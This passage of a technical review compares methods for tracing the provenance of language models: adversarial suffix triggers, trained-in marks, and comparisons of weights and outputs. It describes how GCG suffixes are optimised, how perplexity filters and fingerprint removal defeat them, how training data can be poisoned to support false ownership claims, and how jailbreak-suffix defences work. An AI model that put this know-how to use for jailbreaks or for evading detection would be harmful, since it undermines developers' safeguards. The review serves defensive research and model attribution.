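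*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses an even simpler fingerprint, the distribution of a model's one-token answers to ten kinds of task in four languages. It covered 165 commercially served models with about 326,000 requests, for less than 35 dollars. At the threshold where false matches and false misses are equally common, both rates were 7.3 per cent. They rose to only 10.6 per cent when each check used about 120 queries, whereas LLMPrint's text-only test uses 250 times as many.

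The two error rates measure different things, since *One Token Is Enough* compared samples from the same served model and did not test fine-tuned derivatives. Ordinary deployment can also disturb weak signals. In 10 of the paper's 34 comparisons between providers offering nominally the same model, the answers differed more than those of different models normally do. In some of these cases, a provider may have substituted another model, or only quantised the weights or added a system prompt. The answer distributions alone can't show which.

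## Detection of the triggers and disputes over ownership

The operator of a suspect service receives every trigger an examiner sends and can refuse those that look nothing like a normal question. Even if the trigger goes unnoticed and the suspect model produces the target output, the operator can dispute what the match proves about ownership.

### How unusual a trigger looks

The perplexity of a text *x* of *n* tokens, which rises as the text becomes less probable under a model, is

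PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)).

If the scoring model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word makes certain next words likely. GCG strings score high because the search picks tokens using a loss that measures only their effect on the target model, regardless of how well they fit their neighbours.

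*SRAF* reports that the log perplexities of TRAP's and ProFLingo's triggers under GPT-2 cluster between 7 and 10. If the logarithms are natural, this is a perplexity of roughly 1,100 to 22,000. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give any text a perplexity of 50,257.

Gubri and colleagues concede that a perplexity filter could defeat TRAP. In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about their own triggers, which start from tokens to which the model assigns especially low probability. The triggers' perplexities differed clearly from those of 900 ordinary programming prompts. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that the operator of a copied model could completely defeat verification by ProFLingo and RoFL with little loss of quality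 for ordinary users.

### Triggers with lower perplexity

Gubri and colleagues suggest adding the prompt's log perplexity to the loss, so that the search looks for a suffix that is both effective and fairly natural. Other researchers had already done this for jailbreaks, but Gubri and colleagues did not test it on TRAP. Tsai and colleagues did test a similar change to RAFP, with the loss

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + *λ* PPL(*x*),

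where *x* is the trigger, *y* the recorded answer and *λ* the weight of the penalty. They then applied a perplexity filter to the triggers and measured how many still worked on Llama 2 7B, before and after fine-tuning.

| Penalty weight *λ* | Triggers rejected by the filter (%) | Match rate before fine-tuning (%) | Match rate after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 90 | 80 |
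| 0.3 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 60 |

A trigger is useful against a filtered service only if it passes the filter and also works. Tsai and colleagues normally used ten triggers per model, so with *λ* = 0.1 the filter presumably rejected two, and two failed on the fine-tuned model. Between six and eight would then pass both tests, depending on whether the same triggers failed both. With *λ* = 0.3 the number falls to five or six. The smallest penalty tested is therefore the best, though a smaller one might be better. Without a filter, however, the original triggers work best, so an owner who doesn't know whether the operator uses a filter would want some triggers of each kind.

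The penalty may weaken RAFP in particular, because RAFP relies on rare prompts to survive fine-tuning and the penalty pushes the triggers back towards ordinary text. The falling match rates fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a search with two goals achieves each of them less well.

LLMPrint has no perplexity term in its loss, but Hu and colleagues report that 242 of its 300 prompts for Llama 3 8B (80.7 per cent) still passed a perplexity detector. With only those prompts, recognition of further-trained derivatives fell from 95.6 to 94.4 per cent with grey-box access and from 94.4 to 92.2 per cent with text only. Recognition of quantised copies did not change. The drop is small because LLMPrint needs only a pattern across many prompts. DataSentinel, a detector that uses a fine-tuned language model to spot prompt injections, let 95 per cent of the prompts through, and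 recognition stayed the same.

### Why the two pass rates are not comparable

At the smallest penalty, 80 per cent of RAFP's triggers passed the filter, almost the same share as for LLMPrint, but the two filters were very different. Hu and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2 and set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of 1,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. Tsai and colleagues apparently computed it with Llama 2 7B, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

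The choice of percentile alone can determine whether a filter detects a trigger. Suppose the log perplexity of ordinary prompts follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The 95th percentile is then a perplexity of about 280, and the 99.9th is about 1,200. A trigger with a perplexity of 600 would be caught by a filter set at the 95th percentile but not by one set at the 99.9th.

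The stricter filter would also reject about one in twenty prompts like those used to set its threshold, compared with one in a thousand for the more lenient filter. Few commercial services could turn away that many legitimate requests, so the test of RAFP was unrealistically harsh in this respect. LLMPrint's threshold has a different problem, because the 99.9th percentile of 1,000 questions depends on the one or two strangest questions in the sample. A fair comparison would apply the same scoring model to both sets of triggers and set the thresholds so that both filters reject the same share of ordinary prompts.

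*SRAF* lowers the perplexity of its triggers by placing 64 optimised tokens in the cells of a table. Measured with GPT-2, the triggers' perplexity largely overlaps with that of natural-language prompts. Descriptive column headings and a balanced layout lowered perplexity further, while the average match rate varied by only 4 percentage points between designs. The paper attributes the lower perplexity to language models having seen many tables, where odd combinations of words are less surprising than in a sentence.

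Averaging probably contributes as well, because the headings and dividers are easy to predict. In a hypothetical example, 64 tokens with an average log-probability of −9 have a perplexity of about 8,100. Adding 100 ordinary tokens with an average of −2 lowers the whole prompt's perplexity to about 113, even though the 64 tokens are no easier to predict. The evidence in *SRAF* covers one statistic from one scoring model, which is too little to support its claim that its triggers are statistically indistinguishable from natural language. *SRAF* also gives no pass rate for any filter, so its triggers can't be ranked against those of RAFP or LLMPrint.

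### What a match proves about ownership

A match is evidence that the suspect model is the reference model or descends from it. For an open-weight model such as Llama 2, this may be enough, because nobody disputes that Meta made it. If the model was secret until it leaked, or if two companies claim it, the owner also has to show that the reference model was theirs first.

A working trigger can't prove who owns a model, because anyone with the weights can make one. *iSeal* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint trained into the model, argues that fingerprints that leave the weights unchanged generally share this defect. It argues that even someone with only API access could extract similar features and falsely claim the model.

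Tsai and colleagues estimate the chance of forging a RAFP fingerprint at about 2 in 10³⁰, but this assumes the forger guesses the answer blindly. Anyone who can query the model can instead send it a strange prompt and record the reply. The calculation also assumes that each of the nine answer tokens is drawn from 2,000 equally likely ones. The figure of 2,000 comes from how RAFP chooses the prompt tokens, but the answer consists of the model's most probable tokens.

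A dishonest claimant who owns a different model might also want to show that a competitor copied it. Someone with the weights of both models could fit one suffix to the pair and present the shared answer as proof that one came from the other. Gubri and colleagues made suffixes for two models at once that worked more than 80 per cent of the time on both Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B.

### Commitments published before release

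The usual remedy is a *commitment*, a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Tsai and colleagues propose publishing hashes of the triggers. The following procedure includes the random number that such schemes normally use.

1. Before releasing the model, the owner makes a set of triggers and records the answers.
2. The owner combines each trigger and its answer with a long random number and computes a *hash* of the result. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Anyone who has the text can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from it or find another text that gives the same string. The random number stops others from testing guesses, which matters for triggers built around simple questions.
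3. The owner publishes the hashes on a public platform that records the date, and keeps the triggers secret.
4. When a suspect model appears, the owner sends it some of the secret triggers.
5. If the answers match, the owner reveals one or more triggers with their answers and random numbers. A judge, meaning whoever decides the dispute, recomputes the hashes and checks the date. The judge then sends the triggers to the suspect model and to unrelated models, which should not give the same answers.

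*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter version in which the commitment also covers the claimant's identity and model. The judge checks that the claimant's model and the suspect model both give the expected answers, and that the commitment is valid and predates any commitment by the other side.

If the commitment is older than the suspect model, the claimant cannot have fitted the triggers to that model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) explains that when a fingerprint encodes an owner's code in a model's answers, a claimant who chooses the decoding key after seeing the answers can read any code into them, even if nobody marked the model. Better error correction doesn't prevent this, because the false claimant's code decodes without errors. A dated commitment does, because it stops every claimant, including the honest owner, from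 choosing the key afterwards.

Dates also settle most disputes between two people who hold working triggers for the same model. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the later registration is invalid. But relying on dates removes some of the flexibility that made adversarial triggers attractive. An owner can still make new triggers years after release, but so can everyone else, and the new triggers don't give the owner priority. An owner who committed to a hash of the weights before release would be in a better position, because the hash would show who had the model first, and later triggers would only need to show that another model was derived from it.

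### False claims prepared in advance

A commitment does not stop a claimant from preparing triggers that work on many models and registering them before the competitor's model exists. Liu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by making false claims against models that the supposed owner had never seen. They tested five ownership schemes, including the conferrable examples of Lukas and colleagues. In realistic configurations, the false claims succeeded against every scheme, and also against Amazon's commercial image service, Rekognition.

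Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness in methods that measure how closely two models' outputs agree. A dishonest developer can register inputs so easy that every competent model gives the same confident answer. On a collection of dog pictures, this trick reduced the average distance between the developer's model and independent ones from 0.131 to 0.093 under one such method, ModelDiff. Genuine copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models appeared closer to the developer's model than the copies did.

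Their remedy is to fix the output in advance and optimise the inputs towards it, as TRAP does with its random number. In their tests, this removed all false alarms on independent models. A fixed target is not enough by itself, because Liu and colleagues' false claims also used preset wrong answers. For language models, a dishonest claimant could leave hints to the target in the suffix. Gubri and colleagues made a suffix for 4713 that contained "forty seven" and "XIII". They made it for Llama-2-7B-chat, but it also worked consistently on Guanaco-13B, and a commitment to it would still have been valid.

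The check on unrelated models therefore matters as much as the date. The judge should choose those models and keep the choice secret until the claimant has committed to the triggers. The judge also has to decide how many matches are enough. Liu and colleagues point out that a threshold based on independent models makes false claims easier, while one based on known copies makes it easier for a thief to escape. They want the judge to fix a single threshold before hearing any claim, which requires the judge to train a model and make triggers for it. That is feasible for small image classifiers but very expensive for language models, so a judge would probably have to rely on published language models and their known derivatives.

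Tsai and colleagues describe another way to make a false claim of ownership. Someone publishes a trigger and answer on the web, commits to them, and waits for a developer to train on that page. The finished model then gives the committed answer, and the commitment is older than any the developer could make for that model. In a simulation, longer answers took more training examples to implant, but even answers of 54 tokens took fairly few. Tsai and colleagues recommend using long answers and thoroughly removing duplicates from training data. Liu and colleagues' rules would also make such a claim harder, since the claimant must have committed to a model of their own that gives the same answer.

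Direct comparison of weights can also support false claims of ownership. *SELF* (2025) reports an attack on HuRef, a method that computes a fingerprint from the weights and a set of input tokens. With specially chosen tokens, the fingerprint of the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B closely resembled that of Llama 2 7B.

### Choosing and revealing triggers

If a procedure accepts a single revealed trigger, an owner who has committed to many can choose one that matches and withhold the rest. Suppose the owner has registered 1,000 triggers and an unrelated model matches each with a probability of 0.2 per cent. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. A judge who sees one valid commitment and one match cannot tell how many triggers failed. The owner could fix this by committing to the size of the set and the required number of matches, and letting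 the judge draw at random which triggers to open.

A trigger is of little further use once it has been revealed in public. Confidential proceedings would help only partly, because the test sends the trigger to the operator's servers.

It is less clear whether disclosure also endangers the triggers that remain secret. Tsai and colleagues calculate that an operator who retrained a model on 1,000 random fake triggers would have a chance of less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of matching all ten real ones. This assumes that training on one trigger does not affect the others, but experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that it does. They simulated an operator trying, with different amounts of knowledge, to remove the fingerprint from derivatives of Llama 3 that LLMPrint had recognised.

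| What the operator knew | Derivatives still recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| The triggers, word pairs and search settings | 0 |
| The method, search settings and opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7 |
| Only the general method | 96.7 |

In the middle case the operator had seen none of the real triggers and still removed most of the evidence. Hu and colleagues consider that level of knowledge unrealistic, but their paper gives the instruction and the settings. An owner who uses LLMPrint should therefore replace the published instruction with a private one. Revealing a few triggers in a dispute also reveals that private instruction, so it would be prudent to change it for the next set.

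All these procedures need a judge that both sides trust. Shao and colleagues give this role to a third party that keeps the register and runs the tests, but they note that there are no mature legal provisions for it. The judge needs the claimant's weights, which a company may be reluctant to hand over if its model is secret. The judge must also be sure that the service under test is the one ordinary customers use. Liu and colleagues note that the judge can query the suspect model without telling its operator, so the operator is less likely to swap in a different model at the last minute.

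### Models that resist adversarial suffixes

Safety researchers are trying to remove the weakness that adversarial triggers exploit. According to Hu and colleagues, one of LLMPrint's limitations is that it depends on a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, which may vary between architectures and with future training methods. Adversarial training has already defeated Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint for image classifiers.

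A recent defence goes further and interferes with the search itself. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tune a small set of added weights so that a search for a jailbreak suffix tends either to get stuck or to end in a suffix containing one of 100 marked "trap" strings. The developer can then recognise the suffix as one that somebody optimised against this model. Across three models and five attack methods, the average success rate fell from 53 to 1 per cent. (The abstract gives the result as below 0.01 per cent, apparently a confusion of a fraction with a percentage.)

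That 1 per cent excludes successful jailbreaks whose suffixes could be traced. With those included, 124 attacks succeeded, or about 8 per cent if each of the 15 combinations covered all 100 test questions. The figures for GCG matter most for fingerprinting. GCG succeeded in about 35 per cent of attempts without the defence and in 9 out of 300, or 3 per cent, with it. Only four of those nine suffixes were traceable. Extending the search to 4,000 steps produced no successes on Qwen 2.5 7B, so a longer search may not get around the defence.

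Du and colleagues tested jailbreaks, however, and trained the defence on harmful questions from the same collection that they used to test it. They did not look at whether a search could still find a suffix that makes the model answer 314. If the defence does carry over to harmless targets, its effect on fingerprinting will depend on who applies it:

- A developer who applies it before release makes it harder for outsiders to create triggers from the published weights. The developer still has the earlier version, and can make triggers on that and keep those that also work on the released model.
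- An operator who applies it to a copy has no influence on the search, which runs on the original weights. For existing triggers, the defence is then one more round of fine-tuning, and they may or may not survive it.

A model that resists jailbreaks isn't necessarily hard to fingerprint. Tan and colleagues' GCG jailbreaks succeeded only 4 per cent of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, though their search was short. With the same model as the reference, LLMPrint still recognised all 121 further-trained derivatives from their output probabilities and 92.6 per cent from text alone. A jailbreak has to overcome a refusal that the developer trained deliberately, whereas LLMPrint only has to change which of two harmless words the model favours. Developers have little reason to train against that, and a model always gives one of the two words a higher probability.

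Methods that force a complete answer, such as TRAP and ProFLingo, are probably more exposed, because a model that gives less weight to meaningless text is harder to push into a wrong answer. Operators have legitimate reasons to harden a model against adversarial suffixes, so if triggers stop working on a hardened copy, the examiner can't infer from this alone that the operator was trying to hide the model's origin.

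## How the triggers compare with other ways of identifying a model

An owner can train a secret mark into a model instead of searching for triggers, and an examiner can compare two models' weights, internal activations or ordinary answers. These methods need different kinds of access to the model, and some require the owner to act before release. Their accuracy is harder to compare, because research groups have published very different error rates for the same methods.

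### Marks trained into the weights

In Instructional Fingerprinting, a method from 2024, the owner fine-tunes the model on a few secret prompts until it gives a secret answer to each. Anyone who knows the prompts can then test a suspect model with black-box access. Despite the name, many researchers would call this a watermark because it changes the weights. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have called the same mechanism both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking".

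Later fine-tuning can weaken or remove the mark. In *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) marked three models in this way and then fine-tuned them on a large collection of program code. Before fine-tuning, all three gave the secret answers every time. Afterwards, Llama 2 gave them 88 per cent of the time, Mistral 7B 25 per cent of the time, and the first LLaMA never.

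Their own method, PlugAE, adds a made-up word such as "mkahg" to the vocabulary and leaves the model's main layers unchanged. It optimises the word's embedding until the model answers test questions wrongly whenever the word appears. This search doesn't use GCG's token swaps. After the same fine-tuning, the match rates were 98, 98 and 78 per cent. The embedding had not changed, presumably because the training data never contained the word. But whoever copies the model can delete the word from the vocabulary, and Yang and colleagues concede that the change might be detected or removed.

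MergePrint combines an optimised trigger with a trained-in mark. The owner first runs GCG to find an input that pushes the model towards a chosen answer, then fine-tunes the weights until the model reliably gives that answer. Because the input already makes the answer more likely, the weights need to change less. Both steps use a simulated merge of the owner's model with its base model, because merging shrinks the changes made by fine-tuning and so weakens ordinary marks.

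### Comparing weights and activations

If the suspect model's weights are available, the examiner can compare them directly. A simple comparison fails if somebody has reordered the numbers inside the network, which need not affect its output. HuRef therefore compares products of weight matrices. Suppose the output of matrix *A* feeds into matrix *B*, and a copier reorders the values passed between them. This replaces *A* with *AP* and *B* with *P*ᵀ*B*, where *P* is a permutation matrix, but the product stays the same:

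(*AP*)(*P*ᵀ*B*) = *A*(*PP*ᵀ)*B* = *AB*.

REEF compares activations instead. It feeds the same texts to both models and records in a table, for each model, how similar the activations are for every pair of texts. The score, called centred kernel alignment, is the cosine similarity of the two tables after centring. The accuser in the Solar dispute had left out the centring step. The size of the tables depends only on the number of texts, so REEF can compare models of different widths.

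*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on its LeaFBench benchmark of 149 model instances from seven lineages. HuRef reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.994 and recognised 94 per cent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. REEF reached 0.896 and 63 per cent. *SELF*, which proposes a rival weight-based method, repeated the test on 65 of the models, where HuRef scored 0.987 and REEF 0.878. Every method in the repeat test missed one merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

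The highest score in *SoK*, 0.995, went to a method that uses only how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer. The accusation against Huawei's Pangu model rested on a statistic of this kind. The score is weak evidence of how often two new, independently trained models would look alike, because the benchmark covers only seven lineages, and all its comparisons of unrelated models come from the 21 possible pairs of those lineages.

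LeaFBench's "distilled" models include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on another model's answers. Such models inherit weights from the lineage they are assigned to, so recognising them does not show that a method can detect distillation into fresh weights.

### Comparing ordinary answers

LLMmap needs only text from the suspect model. It sends a small set of hand-written prompts, uses a neural network to convert the answers into a list of numbers, and picks the known model with the most similar list. On LeaFBench its AUC was 0.632. Hu and colleagues gave it a database of their five reference models, and it recognised 79 per cent of the further-trained derivatives of Llama 3 8B, with 8 per cent false positives. On quantised models it recognised only 33 per cent, with 56 per cent false positives, a poor result that remains unexplained.

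*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena) checks how often two models continue random prompts with the same token. This method also works with text alone and needs no search. A similar comparison far outperformed the shortened LLMPrint in the *Stemma* test. However, every model in that test received plain text, and an examiner cannot ensure this on a service that adds its own template.

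A product's restrictions can also block some prompts in a fixed set. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, note that a safety filter may block some of LLMmap's prompts because they are injection attempts, and that a medical assistant may refuse a programming question. AdaptPrint has an auxiliary model write questions on the service's subject. The questions should have a fairly stable answer without being trivial, because a request for a poem gives different results each time and a simple factual question gives the same result on every model.

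AdaptPrint then compares the service with a pool of known models, which answer the same questions, continue the service's answers, and respond to follow-up questions about those answers. Starting from the service's own answers carries over some of the influence of its hidden system prompt. With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6 per cent of the time, 32.5 percentage points above the baseline, and in the top five 92.1 per cent of the time. AdaptPrint also addresses TRAP's trouble with restrictive system prompts, since a tax assistant has no reason to refuse a tax question. But its first choice was still wrong about one time in five, which is too often to support an accusation based on this test alone.

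FLIPS, the test based on "random" sequences of two words, has a narrower purpose, which is to identify which configuration of a model is running. Richardeau and colleagues retrained LLMmap for the same task, and it identified at most 33 per cent of configurations, compared with 77 per cent for FLIPS. Most of FLIPS's errors confused two configurations of the same model. It got the underlying model wrong only 1 per cent as often as a random guess would, and the system prompt 25 per cent as often. FLIPS can therefore also pick a model from a known list, although these results assume that the operator does not try to make the test give a wrong result.

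*SetPrint* (2026) tests whether two models share a lineage by comparing how their answers change when a prompt is misspelled. It misspells a programming question by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. The test uses four questions, each in its original form and four misspelled versions, and collects ten answers to every prompt. This takes 200 answers per model, compared with the 30,000 queries in LLMPrint's text-only test.

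### Why TRAP's false positive rate ranges from under 1 to 63 per cent

Gubri and colleagues reported false positive rates below 1 per cent for TRAP, but Hu and colleagues found rates of 50 per cent or more when they ran the released code with three-digit targets.

| Reference model | Suspect models | True positive rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | further trained | 59.6 | 50.0 |
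| Llama 3 8B | quantised | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | further trained | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | quantised | 70.3 | 63.3 |

The two groups counted different things. Gubri and colleagues reported the share of single answers that contained the target, whereas Hu and colleagues reported the share of suspect models that they declared a match. Their paper does not state how many matching answers this took. If one was enough, a low rate per answer would become a high rate per model. At the 0.83 per cent that Gubri and colleagues gave for three-digit targets on Llama-2-7B-chat, the chance of at least one match in 100 independent answers is

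1 − 0.9917¹⁰⁰ ≈ 57 per cent.

Even if each answer had only the theoretical minimum 0.1 per cent chance of matching, 1,000 answers would produce at least one match 63 per cent of the time. Both results fall within the range Hu and colleagues measured, so a lenient counting rule is the most likely explanation. It is hard to believe that half of all unrelated models give the same three-digit number to the same prompt.

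But a lenient rule should also have pushed the true positive rate close to 100 per cent. If each of 100 suffixes had even a 5 per cent chance of working on a quantised copy, at least one would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet 21 per cent of Llama's quantised copies and 30 per cent of Mistral's produced no match, so the suffixes must have worked very poorly on these copies. One possible reason is that both reference models are base models without instruction training, whereas Gubri and colleagues tested TRAP only on chat models, which can follow a request for a random number. Some of the copies may also have been fine-tuned before they were quantised.

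With these error rates, a match multiplies the odds of descent by only 1.1 to 1.3. The experiment shows that TRAP, used this way, is almost worthless for tracing derivatives of a base model, but not that its suffixes transfer to half of all unrelated models.

### Triggers that fail on their own reference model

The plain GCG triggers that Tsai and colleagues used as a baseline for RAFP worked on their own reference models only 25 to 80 per cent of the time. TRAP's four-digit suffixes, which also come from GCG, worked 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Search length probably explains much of this gap. Tsai and colleagues stopped the baseline search at its first success, when the target may be only slightly more probable than the next-best answer, while TRAP's search continued well beyond that point.

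Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because a trigger that succeeded once should succeed again if the prompt is identical and the software always picks the most probable token. Either the test conditions, such as the template, differed from those of the search, or many searches never succeeded. The match rates alone are not enough to tell these two causes apart.

### Conflicting scores after fine-tuning

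The RAP-SM team reported match rates after fine-tuning of 5 to 37 per cent for TRAP and 54 to 74 per cent for ProFLingo. Yang and colleagues found much lower rates on published derivatives. TRAP never worked on Guanaco, derived from LLaMA, or Zephyr, derived from Mistral 7B. ProFLingo worked 14 per cent of the time on Guanaco and 12 per cent on Zephyr.

For ProFLingo, the amount of fine-tuning could explain much of the difference. In Jin and colleagues' own experiment, the match rate fell from 62 per cent early in fine-tuning to as low as 24 per cent. Rates of 54 to 74 per cent would fit light fine-tuning, but community developers often train for longer.

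The scores also depend on how matches are counted. Yang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and scored the share of all answers that matched. Jin and colleagues gave such models three attempts per trigger. Three attempts could raise a match rate of 14 per cent to as much as 36 per cent, close to several of the scores in their table, but would make no difference if a few triggers always worked and the rest never did.

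Neither explanation accounts for ProFLingo's false positives. Yang and colleagues found that triggers made for LLaMA matched 20 per cent of the time on an unrelated Mistral chat model, more often than on Guanaco. In Jin and colleagues' tests, no unrelated model exceeded 4 per cent. Looser matching of the answers might be responsible, but the gap remains unexplained. The difference between TRAP's 37 per cent in the RAP-SM team's test and its zero on both of Yang and colleagues' derivatives is also unexplained.

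Yang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.67 for TRAP on the LLaMA lineage, compared with 1.00 for PlugAE. Their test set had three members of that lineage: LLaMA itself, Vicuna and Guanaco. Suppose a test recognises the exact reference model and gives every other model a score of zero. The reference model then ranks above all unrelated models, and the two derivatives tie with them, so the AUC is

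(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67.

TRAP's score is therefore what a perfect test of exact identity would get. PlugAE's score was perfect, but Yang and colleagues inserted the marked word into the existing derivatives themselves. In practice, a derivative would have to inherit it.

### What an outside benchmark measured

Most of these comparisons come from groups promoting a competing method. *SoK* is closer to a neutral test because Shao and colleagues had no method of their own competing with the trigger methods, and the simple baseline they designed had the lowest AUC of all eight methods. They did not test ProFLingo, so Yang and colleagues' results are the closest to an independent check on that method.

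TRAP had the highest AUC of the four black-box methods, at 0.712. But at a threshold that only 1 per cent of unrelated pairs passed, it recognised 22.7 per cent of related pairs, the lowest share of the four. It took nearly 11,000 seconds on four models, even with a search of 100 steps instead of 1,500, while the fastest weight-based methods took under 50 seconds. Shao and colleagues considered 100 steps sufficient, but Gubri and colleagues found their best suffixes after about 1,200 steps on average.

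These scores again measure lineage, and they depend heavily on the make-up of LeaFBench. Of its 149 instances, 84 are the seven chat models running with different system prompts, sampling settings, retrieved documents or deliberate interference. Counting the original, each chat model appears 13 times with the same weights, in a lineage of 19 to 25 instances, while a base model appears only once.

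A perfect test of exact identity would recognise the 13 instances and score all others at zero. In a lineage of 20, its AUC would be 13/20 + 0.5 × 7/20 = 0.825. It would average 0.81 over the seven chat models, compared with 0.84 for TRAP. With a base model as the reference, it would average only 0.52, compared with 0.59 for TRAP. Shao and colleagues attribute the weakness of black-box methods on base models to their more random output. That may contribute, but the composition of the benchmark alone would produce the same pattern for TRAP.

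TRAP does fall short on the stricter measure. Across all 13 reference models, LeaFBench has 279 related pairs, of which 97 share the same weights. A test that perfectly identified shared weights would therefore recognise 35 per cent of related pairs, with no false positives. TRAP recognised 22.7 per cent, so it missed at least a third of the same-weight pairs, and more if some of its matches were derivatives. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution, reached 35.6 per cent.

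Some of TRAP's misses may have come from the short search and others from the altered prompts. TRAP's AUC was 0.70 when the service added retrieved documents and about 0.76 when only the sampling settings changed. In another variant, a small model rewrites the user's message before the main model receives it, which would normally destroy an optimised suffix.

### Choosing a method

When the suspect's weights are available, comparing them with the reference model's is faster and more accurate than using any trigger in these tests. Triggers are most useful when the examiner has only text from the suspect but has the weights of a reference model that nobody marked before release. An owner who has not yet released a model can both train a mark into it and register triggers in advance.

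| Suspect's weights available? | Reference model already released? | Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Exact identity | Direct comparison of the weights | A quantised copy is no longer identical |
| Yes | Yes or no | Lineage | HuRef, with unrelated models for comparison | Can miss a merge that contains little of the reference model |
| No | Yes or no | Exact identity, whatever the settings | TRAP, with several new suffixes | Some system prompts and rewritten messages defeat it |
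| No | Yes or no | Exact identity, including the settings | FLIPS | Poor at recognising configurations it has not seen |
| No | Yes | Which of many known models | AdaptPrint | About one wrong first choice in five |
| No | Yes | Lineage | LLMPrint or RAFP; agreement on ordinary prompts if the template is known | Heavy further training and unfamiliar templates |
| No | No | Lineage | Instructional Fingerprinting or MergePrint, plus registered triggers | Fine-tuning can erase the mark |
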